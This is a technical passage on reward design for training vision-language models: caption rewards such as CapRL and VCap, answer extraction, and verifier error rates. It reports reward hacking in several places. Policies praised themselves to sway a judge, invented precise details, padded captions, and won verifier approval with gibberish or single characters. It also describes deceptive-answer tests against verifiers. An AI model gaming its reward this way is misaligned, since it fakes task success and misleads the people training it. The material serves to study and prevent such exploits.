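A specialized geometry set was still useful despite MMK12's wider range of topics. After Meng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on MMK12, its score on the geometry problems in MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, fell from 74.0 to 56.7. A second stage of training on Geometry3K raised it to 70.2. That stage also added a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, so the new data may not account for the whole recovery.

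Later descriptions of MMK12 don't match the original, presumably because different versions exist. *NoisyRollout* reports 6,400 training problems and describes converting them from multiple choice, although Meng and colleagues had kept no multiple-choice problems for training. Vero-600K contains 6,869 problems from MMK12, some with option letters as answers.

### When the text repeats the diagram

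A numeric target stops a policy from picking an answer from a list, but it may still be able to answer without the diagram, because exam questions often describe their diagrams in words. In the Vero-600K problem about three parallel lines, the text gives everything except the positions of the two angles. Without the diagram, a policy could guess that the angles add up to 180°, take seven tenths of that, and get the correct answer, 126.

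In *GeoQA*, ten students who had scored in the top 1% on China's university entrance exam first tried the problems using only the text, though they could draw their own diagrams. They got 63.0% right, and 92.3% once they had the real diagrams. Each question had four options, so some of the correct text-only answers were probably guesses, but the text must have been enough for many of the problems.

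The text in Geometry3K repeats much less of what the diagrams show. Its annotators recorded 27,213 facts from the diagrams and 6,293 from the texts, or about nine and two per problem. *GeoFocus* (2026) likewise notes that most of the critical information is in the images. Converters can deliberately make questions depend on the image. Kazemi and colleagues made one version of their problems with all the necessary information in the text and another with part of it only in the image. Geo170K is more likely to have questions that can be answered without the image, because the ChatGPT model that rewrote them never saw the diagrams.

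The original wording of the circle problem also lets a policy guess the answer without seeing the diagram. From the chord and the incorrect arc, the policy could assume that L is the midpoint of the arc and calculate 8.79. That is within 3% of 8.94, so a verifier with the GeomVerse tolerance would accept it.

Even on Geometry3K, a policy can improve without seeing the diagrams. Zhang and colleagues replaced all the training images with blank ones and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the numeric answers. Its accuracy on test problems with their diagrams still rose, as it did when they instead paired each training question with a random diagram from another problem. They suggest that some responses invented visual details but contained sound reasoning and reached the right number, so the reward reinforced that reasoning. Training with the real diagrams gave this model the best average across several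 benchmarks, so the diagrams did help. But because blank images also produced gains, rising accuracy on numeric geometry problems is weak evidence that a policy has learned to read diagrams.

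## Turning captions and image descriptions into checkable questions

Unlike a geometry problem, a caption doesn't come with a question and a correct answer. A converter can still write ordinary questions from a caption, like the ones about the horse and its load of hay. Training on these questions improves the policy's answers, but a developer may want it to write better descriptions. In that case, the policy has to write the caption itself, and a program has to compute a reward from it.

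### Why a stored caption is a poor reference answer

The obvious way to score the policy's caption is to compare it with one that a person wrote. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE reward a caption for using the reference's wording. Suppose the reference is "A horse carrying a large load of hay and two people sitting on it." One rollout is the same except for "wood" instead of "hay". It gets the load wrong, but thirteen of its fourteen words match. Another rollout, "Two riders are perched on top of a horse piled high with dried grass," is right, but only five of its fourteen words match. GRPO would reinforce the first rollout and push the policy away from the second.

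Longer captions make this worse, because there are more facts to choose from and more ways to word each one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *VCap* that rewards of this kind are highest when a caption contains exactly the same facts as the reference. The policy therefore earns nothing for accurate details that the reference leaves out, and it is rewarded for repeating the reference's mistakes.

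### How CapRL scores a caption

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, replaced the reference caption with a set of questions. Their idea was that a good caption should let a reader who can't see the image answer questions about it. The method, which they released in September 2025, has five steps:

1. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes five multiple-choice questions about each image, including the answers and the distractors.
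2. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tries every question with and without the image. The dataset keeps only the questions that need the image.
3. The policy receives the image and an instruction to describe it, and writes several captions. It never receives the questions.
4. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers the questions from each caption.
5. The share of correct answers becomes the caption's reward.

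In symbols, the reward for a caption *c* is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,M(c,\ \mathrm{shuffle}(q_k)) = a_k\,\big]$$

where *M* is the text-only model, *q*ₖ is a question drawn at random from those about the image, *a*ₖ is its reference answer, and *N* is the number of draws. The bracket counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Language models prefer some option positions to others, so the program shuffles the options before each attempt. There is no format reward, because the whole response is the caption.

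The text-only model can also choose a fifth option, that the caption doesn't contain the answer. In one example from its instructions, the caption describes a child waving a British flag, and the question is what color the flag is. The model should choose the fifth option, even though anyone who knows the flag could answer, so that a caption gets credit only for what it describes.

### Two captions and four questions

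Suppose the photograph of the hay shows a brown horse on a dirt road, and the filter has kept four questions about it. The short caption is the reference caption quoted above, and the fuller caption is "A brown horse on a dirt road carries a load of hay and two people."

| Question | Reference answer | From the short caption | From the fuller caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the horse carrying besides people? | hay | correct | correct |
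| How many people are on the load? | two | correct | correct |
| What color is the horse? | brown | no answer | correct |
| What is the road made of? | dirt | no answer | correct |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **1** |

If four of eight rollouts are like the short caption and four are like the fuller one, the short ones get an advantage of −1 and the fuller ones get +1. The short caption contains no mistakes, but training still makes it less likely because it answers fewer questions.

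Without the fifth option, the text-only model would have to guess among the other four whenever the caption didn't help. The short caption would then score 0.625 on average, and the difference between the two captions would shrink.

### Filtering the questions

The filter keeps a question if the small model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Single attempts would be unreliable, so Xing and colleagues ran four with the image and four without, shuffled the options each time, and set a threshold. Requiring all four answers without the image to be wrong would be too strict, because a model that guesses among four options gets at least one of four attempts right 68% of the time. About 75,000 images and their questions remained.

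Xing and colleagues tested the filter by training one model on 20,000 examples it had kept and another on 20,000 it had rejected. The model trained on rejected examples scored 1.1 points lower on average. When the text-only model can answer without the caption, a bad caption gets as much reward as a good one, which is a form of spurious reward. The gap is small, which they attribute to a strict filter that also rejected some questions that revealed little or nothing about the answer.

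The filter keeps only questions the model answers correctly with the image, and the policy starts out as that same model, so it can already answer most of them when asked directly. The reward presumably teaches it to write down what it can already recognize, more than to recognize anything new.

One question per image gives almost all the gain of two or three. In a test with 20,000 images, training with one question each raised the average on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and two or three questions raised it to 48.5. This makes sense because the policy describes the image without being given the question, so it can improve its chances only by describing more of the image. Using more draws per caption also helped only slightly. The average was 47.3 with one draw, 48.4 with four and 48.3 with eight.

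### What CapRL achieved

Xing and colleagues evaluated the captions with Prism, in which one model describes an image and a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the description. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks and the score on InfoVQA, a benchmark of infographics. In two of the runs, a judge model rated the captions instead.

| Captioning model | Average | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|
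| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model, trained with the UnifiedReward judge | 38.4 | 33.6 |
| The same model, trained with a Qwen2.5-VL-3B judge | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| The same model, trained with CapRL | 48.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without this training | 48.3 | 60.8 |

The trained model matches a model about 24 times its size. Most of the gain came from charts and infographics, where a caption can list many labels and numbers. On MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, the score rose only from 22.6 to 23.4.

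Prism is almost the same procedure as the reward, and the text-only model in the evaluation was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so these scores mostly show that the policy improved at the task it was rewarded for. A second experiment is more convincing. Xing and colleagues used the trained model to recaption the images in two existing caption datasets, then trained new vision-language models on either the old or the new captions. The new captions raised the average score across 12 benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 with the ShareGPT4V images and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the DenseFusion images. The new models received the benchmark images directly, so the captions helped only as training data.

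### CapRL++ and video

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, June 2026) extended the method to video. Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Gemini-3-Flash, generate the questions, so that the dataset depends less on the tendencies of one model. The dataset has about 100,000 question-answer pairs for images and 20,000 for videos. Some video questions are about when something happens, such as the moment a man first opens a blue door.

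The reward has two new terms:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{len}}$$

*R*_acc is the share of correct answers, as before, and α and β are weights. *R*_format checks that timestamps are valid and in chronological order, while the questions about time check whether they are right. *R*_len is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. The policy trains on images first, without the timestamp term, and then on videos.

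This training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on Prism's video version from 41.2 to 47.5, above Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B's 46.0. Training on images before video helped a little, with an average of 26.1 on three video benchmarks, compared with 25.0 for video alone.

The video captions were also useful as training data, mainly because they had timestamps. Yang and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o captions in an existing dataset with their own and trained another model on each version. Their captions raised the score from 14.8 to 31.4 on Charades-STA, which tests models on when events occur, but only from 68.7 to 70.2 on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding.

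### What the questions miss

**Facts that no question asks about.** A caption isn't penalized for omitting a detail that no question asks about. Lu and colleagues argue that question-writing models favor prominent facts that are easy to ask about, and neglect relationships and fine details. Hiding the questions from the policy helps when the gaps vary between images. For example, the policy can learn to mention a horse's color even when no question about that image covers color, because questions about other images do. But if the question writer neglects a whole type of fact, the reward gives the policy no incentive to mention it in any caption.

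**Padding.** A policy that isn't shown the questions can improve its chances of covering the answers by mentioning everything. When Yang and colleagues trained without the length term, captions kept growing, much of the extra text was redundant, and more than 30% of responses were cut off at the length limit. With the term, captions settled at a stable length and scored about as well on video benchmarks, and rollouts were about 9% faster. The term still allows a lot of padding, since 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words.

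**Invented details.** Suppose the policy adds "A white dog runs alongside" to the fuller caption of the horse. The image has no dog, but the text-only model still answers all four questions correctly, so the reward stays at 1. A question about a dog is unlikely, because the question writer works from the image and mostly asks about what is there. An invented detail lowers the reward only if it leads the text-only model to a wrong answer.

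Yang and colleagues' video results are consistent with this. They had a language model compare captions with detailed reference descriptions. Recall is the share of the reference's details that the caption covers, and precision is the share of the caption's details that the language model accepts.

| Benchmark | Recall before training | Recall after | Precision before training | Precision after |
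|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute some of the lost precision to correct details that the references don't include, but they also acknowledge minor errors and occasional hallucinations, and the scores don't separate these causes. The results on images are better. On HAT, a captioning benchmark, training Qwen2.5-VL-3B raised coverage from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. The captions became much more complete without becoming less accurate, although Qwen2.5-VL-72B still scored higher on factuality, at 83.8.

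### Asking a judge instead

A judge model can rate a caption without any questions. Xing and colleagues tested two such judges, which received the image and scored the caption from 1 to 5, and training went wrong with both. One judge, UnifiedReward, was trained on image-generation datasets, where captions are short and describe only the main objects. With this judge, the policy's captions shrank until they consisted only of ":description".

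The Qwen2.5-VL-3B judge preferred long captions. One of the resulting captions describes a bar chart of Republicans' views of Donald Trump. It gives 51% for people aged 50 to 64, though the chart shows 92%, and it calls the 76% and 82% figures for younger groups lower than that 51%. It ends with two paragraphs about how thorough and well organized the description is.

Xing and colleagues' conclusion that such judges are fundamentally unreliable is too strong, because they tested only two, each with about 3 billion parameters, and one still improved the policy's average. Yang and colleagues later wrote only that judges can be unreliable in practice. In their video experiments, training with a judge raised the Prism average from 41.2 to 44.7, more than half the gain from training with questions.

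Sarch and colleagues used a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, for the captioning part of Vero-600K. It scores each response from 1 to 10, sometimes using a reference answer, but it is text-only and can't see the image. In early runs, the policy praised its own responses with closing remarks such as "This satisfies all requirements". In some responses it also explained why it had given no boxed answer, which wouldn't interest a user but might affect the judge's score.

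The policy also invented precise details that made its descriptions look thorough. Descriptions of screenshots included a "15px vertical gap between username and password fields", font sizes, and color codes for both ends of a gradient. Nobody can reliably read such values from a screenshot, and a judge without the image can't even check whether there is a gradient.

The judge's instructions give any response containing self-praise the lowest score, however good the rest of it is, so the policy can't gain reward by praising itself. Sarch and colleagues report that strict instructions were enough to overcome the problem. This is easy to believe for self-praise, which a judge can recognize from the text alone, but an invented measurement is harder to catch because it looks the same as a real one.

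### A reward model with the image and a reference

Lu and colleagues released VCap in May 2026 to reward complete captions while penalizing made-up details. Its reward model receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption. It looks for facts that the policy left out and statements that contradict the reference, then checks each against the image. If the reference and the image disagree, the reward model goes by the image.

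The reward model scores each caption from 0 to 10 on correctness (weight 0.05), completeness (0.04) and text quality (0.01). The reward is the weighted sum, so a perfect caption gets a reward of 1. Repetition and self-praise lower the text-quality score.

The reference doesn't have to be good. For the first round of training, the untrained policy, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, wrote the references itself. For the second round, the model from the first round rewrote them, and training started again from the original policy. Lu and colleagues justify this with a simple probability model. Suppose an image contains *N* facts and the reference states *m* of them, chosen at random. A caption has *c* correct facts and *e* invented ones. The probability that it covers every fact in the reference, and the probability that none of its inventions collides with one, are

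$$P_{\text{complete}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}, \qquad P_{\text{correct}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}.$$

If an image contains ten facts and the reference includes three of them, a caption with five correct facts has a 0.08 probability of covering all three, and a caption with nine has a 0.70 probability. One invented fact goes undetected with probability 0.70, but three all go undetected with probability only 0.29. A caption is certain to cover the reference and have no inventions detected only if it contains all ten facts and no inventions, whatever the reference's length. Training against a weak reference can therefore produce a policy that writes better captions than the reference.

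The assumption that the reference's facts are a random sample is weak. Captioning models, like question writers, are more likely to include prominent facts, and references written by the policy itself will tend to omit the same things as its captions. The formula also misses the invented dog unless the reference contradicts it, but the actual instructions also tell the reward model to look for objects that aren't in the image.

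On CapMAS, a captioning benchmark, factuality rose from 76.3 to 86.4 after two rounds, and coverage rose from 71.3 to 74.2. CapRL's model scored 63.8 on factuality and 69.5 on coverage, but this isn't a fair test of the two rewards because *CapRL* started from an older, smaller model. When a text-only model answered questions using each model's captions, it scored about 66.6 with either set. Captions can therefore be equally useful for answering questions but differ greatly in how much they get wrong.

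Lu and colleagues also retrained the first-round model with parts of the reward model's input missing:

| Input to the reward model, besides the policy's caption | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| Image and reference caption | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| Reference caption only | 81.4 | 73.8 |
| Image only | 76.3 | 70.2 |

On this benchmark, seeing the image made almost no difference when the reward model had a reference. With only the image, the reward model was an ordinary judge, and training with it brought no improvement. This is likely because models compare two texts more reliably than a text and a picture. On a second benchmark, DecapBench, removing the image had a larger effect, lowering the average by 1.7 points, but removing the reference lowered it by 3.8.

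A model found omissions and errors in captions that five systems wrote for 500 images, and human annotators checked its findings. Lu and colleagues compared the rankings based on these checked findings with VCap's reward. The rankings and the reward agreed on which of two captions of the same image was better 61.1% of the time, counting ties as agreement, compared with 50% for chance.

The annotators confirmed 4,137 omissions in the captions from VCap's model and 7,997 in those from GPT-5.4. But VCap's captions were about four times as long, averaging 1,511 words to GPT-5.4's 372, so they had room for many more facts. VCap's reward for images doesn't limit length directly. Only the text-quality score, which makes up at most a tenth of the reward, encourages the model to be concise.

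## Extracting the model's answer and matching it to the reference

Before training starts, the converter reduces most reference answers to a number, a letter or a few words. The policy's responses, however, can run to more than a thousand words and mention several candidate answers, so the verifier has to find the final answer before comparing it with the reference. An error in this step does the same damage as a wrong reference answer, because the policy learns only from the reward.

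### One response from start to finish

The problem about three parallel lines in Vero-600K has the reference answer 126. Under the system prompt that Sarch and colleagues wrote, the policy puts its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The boxed result goes inside the answer, in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around an expression. A good response might end with "The two angles add up to 180°, so the larger one is `\boxed{126^\circ}`." A verifier then works in four steps:

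1. **Locate.** It finds the answer section and copies the contents of the box, `126^\circ`.
2. **Parse.** It drops the degree sign and reads 126 as a number.
3. **Compare.** It checks 126 against the stored 126.
4. **Reward.** It returns 1. In Vero this score makes up 80% of the reward, and the other 20% depends on the layout.

Each step can go wrong even when the policy has solved the problem:

| Step | End of the response | What goes wrong |
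|---|---|---|
| Locate | "The smaller angle is `\boxed{54}` and the larger is `\boxed{126}`." | A program that reads the first box gets 54. |
| Parse | `\boxed{one hundred and twenty-six}` | A parser for mathematical notation finds no number. |
| Compare | `\boxed{7\pi/10}` | This is the same angle in radians, but as a plain number it is about 2.2. |
| Reward | "so the larger angle must be" | The response reached the length limit, and a missing answer earns 0, like a wrong one. |

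Parsing failures of this kind are common. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a text-only evaluation project, gives "one hundred" against "100" as a typical pair that rule-based tools struggle with. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also text-only, adds a third label, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. GRPO still needs a number for each rollout, so a developer who adopts this label has to decide whether to count invalid responses as wrong or drop them from the group.

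### Finding the answer

Even option letters can be hard to extract, because "A" is also an English word. If the policy answers the question about the horse's load with "A horse would not carry bricks, so the answer is B," a pattern that takes the first standalone capital letter returns A. A pattern that matches a letter after "the answer is" returns B, but it has no match in "B is the only load that fits the picture."

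One solution is to have a language model read the response and pick out the answer, which lets the policy write naturally. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a paper on two vision-language models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports that this worked well for simple academic questions, where the answer is usually one number. Across the full range of visual tasks, it was often inaccurate, especially when the policy's answer was very long or kept repeating itself. The paper therefore requires the policy to mark its final answer and compares only the marked text with the reference.

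They also found `\boxed{}` inadequate for some tasks. A model that operates a computer may have to answer with a complicated function call, which can make it hard for a program to tell where the box ends. They added two special markers to the model's vocabulary, one for the start of the answer and one for the end.

A strict layout can cost accuracy, though. Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *You May Speak Freely*, tested models on seven datasets of birds, flowers, aircraft, cars and food, with between 100 and 1,486 possible names in each. In the strict version, a program allowed the model to write only a name from the list. In the free version, the model first answered in its own words, and then the same model, without the image, picked the name that best fitted the answer. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was:

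| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Name from the list, directly | 39.5% |
| Free answer with an instruction to give only the name, then a name from the list | 49.1% |
| Free answer without that instruction, then a name from the list | 56.4% |

Lawrence and colleagues found that the remaining errors came more often from free answers that contained nothing to extract than from extraction itself. For example, an answer might describe a bird without naming the species. They used the method for evaluation, but it would be riskier in training, because the second step always produces a name from the list and a vague answer could earn a reward by luck.

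### Ways of comparing two answers

Once the verifier has an answer, it needs a rule for comparing it with the reference. The main types suit different questions:

| Comparison | Where it fits | Reference answer | Full reward | Little or no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Labels and other short text | coronal | "Coronal" | "coronal plane" |
| Accepted list | Photo questions with several annotators | white, tan, off-white | "tan" | "beige" |
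| Option letter | Exam problems with options | C | "C" | "A" |
| Symbolic equality | Exact mathematical results | 4√5 | √80 | 4√6 |
| Numeric tolerance | Measurements and rounded results | 8.94, within 3% | 8.79 | 8.29 |
| Ordered list | Putting shuffled pieces of an image in order | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| Box overlap | Locating objects | a box around a camera | a box that mostly covers the same area | a box beside the camera |
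| Language-model judge | Captions and open questions | a sample caption | an accurate caption in other words | a caption that misstates the reference |

Math-Verify, the open-source program that Meng and colleagues used to parse the answers in MMK12, checks for **symbolic equality**. It finds a mathematical expression in the text, converts it into symbolic form, and tests whether two such forms are equivalent, so it accepts √80 when the reference is 4√5.

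An equivalence check can be too lenient as well as too strict. If a question asks the policy to simplify (*x*² − 1)/(*x* − 1), the reference answer is *x* + 1. A policy that copies the original fraction into its box has given an equivalent expression without simplifying anything. Liu and colleagues list this among the mistakes that language-model verifiers make, and conclude that a verifier should reject equivalent forms when the task is to simplify. A verifier can do this only if it receives the question along with the two answers.

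**Numeric tolerance** depends on what the number means. A tolerance of 3% is reasonable for a length, but around the year 2015 it would accept anything from 1955 to 2075. The GLM developers allow a tolerance for numbers in charts but make an exception for years. They also point out that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers when the task is to copy text from an image. For copying text, they use a graded reward:

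$$R = 1 - \frac{d(\text{answer},\ \text{reference})}{\max(\text{length of answer},\ \text{length of reference})}$$

Here *d* is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into the other. If a phone has "NOKIA" printed on it and the policy outputs "NOKLA", the distance is 1 and the reward is 0.8. A reward that required an exact match would give "NOKLA" 0, the same as "TOSHIBA".

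**Box overlap** is usually measured as intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. One Vero-600K question asks for the surveillance cameras in a picture, and one of the reference boxes is 20 units wide and 20 high. If the policy's box is the right size but 5 units too far to the right, the boxes share 300 square units out of 500, so the overlap is 0.6. At 8 units too far, the overlap is 0.43. Sarch and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so only the first box counts. A fixed threshold is much stricter for small objects, since the same 8-unit error on a box 200 units wide would leave an overlap of 0.92.

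When a picture contains several cameras, the program first has to match predicted boxes to reference boxes. Vero does this with Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the best overall pairing. The score then accounts for both missing and surplus boxes, so a policy can't raise it by drawing boxes everywhere.

### Routed rewards and a single verifier

Sarch and colleagues built ten reward functions and routed each question to the one that suits its answer type. Besides the comparisons above, the ten include one that tests whether a click lands inside the right area and one that scores an action on a web page by the share of its fields the policy got right. Another gives the share of instructions, such as length limits and required keywords, that the response satisfies. For captions, the reward is (*s* − 1)/9, where *s* is the judge's score from 1 to 10.

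To find out whether this was worth the trouble, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on all of Vero-600K a second time with one general verifier. It first checked whether the two strings were the same apart from capitals and surrounding spaces, and if not, it passed both to Math-Verify. They tested the models on 30 benchmarks:

| Category (number of benchmarks) | Before training | Math-Verify alone | Routed rewards |
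|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and text in images (6) | 57.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Science and mathematics (4) | 41.0 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| Spatial tasks and actions (5) | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| Knowledge and recognition (4) | 49.4 | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| Locating, counting and searching (8) | 50.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Captioning and instruction following (3) | 64.8 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| **Average of all 30** | **52.4** | **51.8** | **57.2** |

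Training with Math-Verify alone lowers the model's overall average, but the whole decline comes from the three captioning and instruction-following benchmarks. On the other 27 benchmarks, the weighted average is about 51.2 before training, 53.8 with Math-Verify and 55.9 with routed rewards. The three captioning and instruction-following benchmarks also account for about two-thirds of the 5.4-point difference in overall average between the two trained models.

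The score in that category must have collapsed because the general verifier gave almost every caption 0, so the policy in effect trained only on questions with short answers. How accurately Math-Verify compares short answers has little to do with the collapse. The score of 34.3 is not far above the 26.8 that Sarch and colleagues measured when they left captioning and instruction following out of the training data.

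The 4-point gap in locating, counting and searching has a similar explanation. Many reference answers are lists of coordinates, which a policy will almost never reproduce exactly. The 3.4-point gap in knowledge and recognition is probably due in part to the lists of accepted answers. Most answers in charts and science are numbers, letters or short text, and routing gained only 0.5 and 0.6 points there. A developer whose dataset contains only such answers could reasonably use the simple verifier.

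### How often verifiers are wrong

The best measurements of verifier errors come from text-only work. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected responses to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to decide whether each response agreed with the reference answer, and its decisions closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They then ran three rule-based verifiers on the responses of a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that also covers subjects such as physics and finance.

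The rule-based verifiers rarely accepted a wrong answer. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct. They were much worse at recognizing correct answers:

| Dataset | String-based verifier from VERL | Qwen-Math verifier | Math-Verify | Math-Verify, then a small language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
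| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 35% | 58% | 47% | not tested |

The percentages are the share of correct answers that each verifier accepted. In one rejected answer, the policy gave an angle as 45° and the reference was π/4. In another, the policy wrote out *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, which the reference wrote as the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from *n*.

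Stronger models had more of their correct answers rejected than weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers are harder to match. If the same thing happens during a training run, the verifier will become less reliable as the policy improves.

The hybrid verifier in the last column of the table runs Math-Verify first, then uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to check only the answers that Math-Verify rejects. The hybrid recovered some correct answers but also accepted slightly more wrong ones. On Skywork-OR1, 95% of the answers it accepted were correct, down from 99%. For ordinary questions about images, the GLM developers also try an exact match first and use a model's judgment if that fails.

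Chen and colleagues tested verifiers on a wider range of questions, using responses from 19 language models. They trained their own verifier, xVerify, to read a whole response and decide whether its final answer is correct. The smallest version has half a billion parameters. These are the shares of all decisions that were right:

| Verifier | Multiple choice | Mathematics | Short answer | Classification |
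|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 53.8% | 86.7% | 71.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 96.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| xVerify, smallest version | 97.9% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 99.6% |

Math-Verify accepted none of the correct answers to the classification questions, where the answer is a label such as a topic. It was built to read formulas, so it can reject correct answers when a developer uses it for every type of question. Even the string match that Sarch and colleagues run before it would probably have accepted many of these answers, provided that the policy put the label in a box.

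The xVerify result on this test slightly overstates its accuracy, since its training data came from the same models and datasets. On a second test with datasets it had not seen, its overall accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o. Its main advantage over GPT-4o is its lower cost. Using GPT-4o to judge the 6,122 responses in the first test cost $13.09, or about a fifth of a cent each. One pass through Vero-600K with eight rollouts per question produces 4.8 million responses, so at that price the judging alone would cost about $10,000.

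How much a better verifier helps depends on the answers in the dataset. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), another text-only project, compared Math-Verify with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 cases and trained models with both kinds of reward. A strong model-based verifier helped most when the answers were hard to verify, and less on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers.

### How errors change the update

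A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Either kind changes the advantages of the whole group. With eight rollouts, the effects look like this:

| The rollouts | Verifier's mistake | Advantages without the mistake | Advantages with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | Rejects 2 correct answers | Correct +1, wrong −1 | Accepted +1.73, rejected and wrong −0.58 |
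| 8 correct | Rejects 1 | All 0 | Accepted +0.38, rejected −2.65 |
| 8 wrong | Accepts 1 | All 0 | Accepted +2.65, the rest −0.38 |

In the first row, suppose the two rejected responses gave the angle as 7π/10. The update makes their correct reasoning less likely and makes the responses that used degrees more likely. Over many updates, the policy will probably learn to write degrees, so the problem tends to shrink, although some training is wasted. It won't shrink if the verifier can't parse any natural form of the answer, because then all eight rewards are 0 and the question provides no training signal.

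False positives are more dangerous because training can make them more frequent. In the third row, a group that should have had no effect gives the strongest possible push towards one wrong answer. If the verifier accepted that answer because of its wording, the policy will use the wording more often and the verifier will accept more wrong answers, so the reward can rise without the policy getting any better at the task.

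Even a moderate rate of false negatives affects many groups. If Math-Verify accepts 88% of correct answers, as it did on Skywork-OR1, and its mistakes are independent, 64% of groups with eight correct rollouts will have at least one rejected. The real share is probably lower, since mistakes tend to cluster on questions whose answers can take several forms.

Huang and colleagues also trained a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different verifiers. One run for each dataset used Math-Verify alone. In the others, Math-Verify passed its rejections either to general-verifier, a small model that another group had trained for checking answers, or to a verifier that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves. The scores are for the best checkpoint of each run:

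| Training data | Before training | Math-Verify alone | With general-verifier | With their own verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Accepting more correct answers helped, especially on the science data, where Math-Verify had rejected more than half of them. But the last column shows that a verifier can do better on a fixed test and still be worse for training. Fine-tuning had made their verifier more accurate on the answers that Math-Verify rejected. During training on DeepscaleR, however, its rewards suddenly rose after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish, and the verifier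 accepted these answers as correct.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on a range of verifiers. Answers consisting of an empty symbol fooled their own verifier 29.5% of the time, an untuned mathematics model of the same size 44.4% of the time, and the smallest xVerify model only 0.2% of the time. They suggest that xVerify is harder to fool because it gives its verdict directly, whereas the others first write out their reasoning, which a deceptive answer can steer. When they trained a policy with a larger xVerify model as the second stage, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

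A test with deceptive answers doesn't predict exactly which weaknesses a policy will find. General-verifier was easy to fool in several of these tests, and accepted 18.1% of the gibberish answers, but Huang and colleagues saw no sign that any policy exploited it. They suspect that their policies were not strong enough to exploit every weakness. If so, these verifiers would be less safe with better models.

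### One weak verifier in a mixed run

Training on images often combines many types of question in one run, each with its own verifier. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes a case in which only some of the verifiers were good. The one for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but two others, for miscellaneous questions about single images and about several images, were not.

The policy learned to exploit both weak verifiers. On single-image questions, it adjusted its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On multi-image questions, it repeatedly found shortcuts that the verifier wrongly rewarded. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped growing, although its verifier was sound. The overall benchmark score declined, and scores on three benchmarks related to science and mathematics (MMMU, MathVista and AI2D) dropped sharply.

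The likely reason is that all the questions update the same weights. If one type of question makes it easy to earn reward with bad answers, the changes that earn this reward also affect how the policy answers everything else. The developers conclude that a flaw in a single verifier can make the whole run collapse. Their curves are consistent with this, but two verifiers were weak at once, and the developers don't describe a matching run with both repaired, so it is hard to tell how much damage either one did alone or whether some other feature of the mixture contributed.

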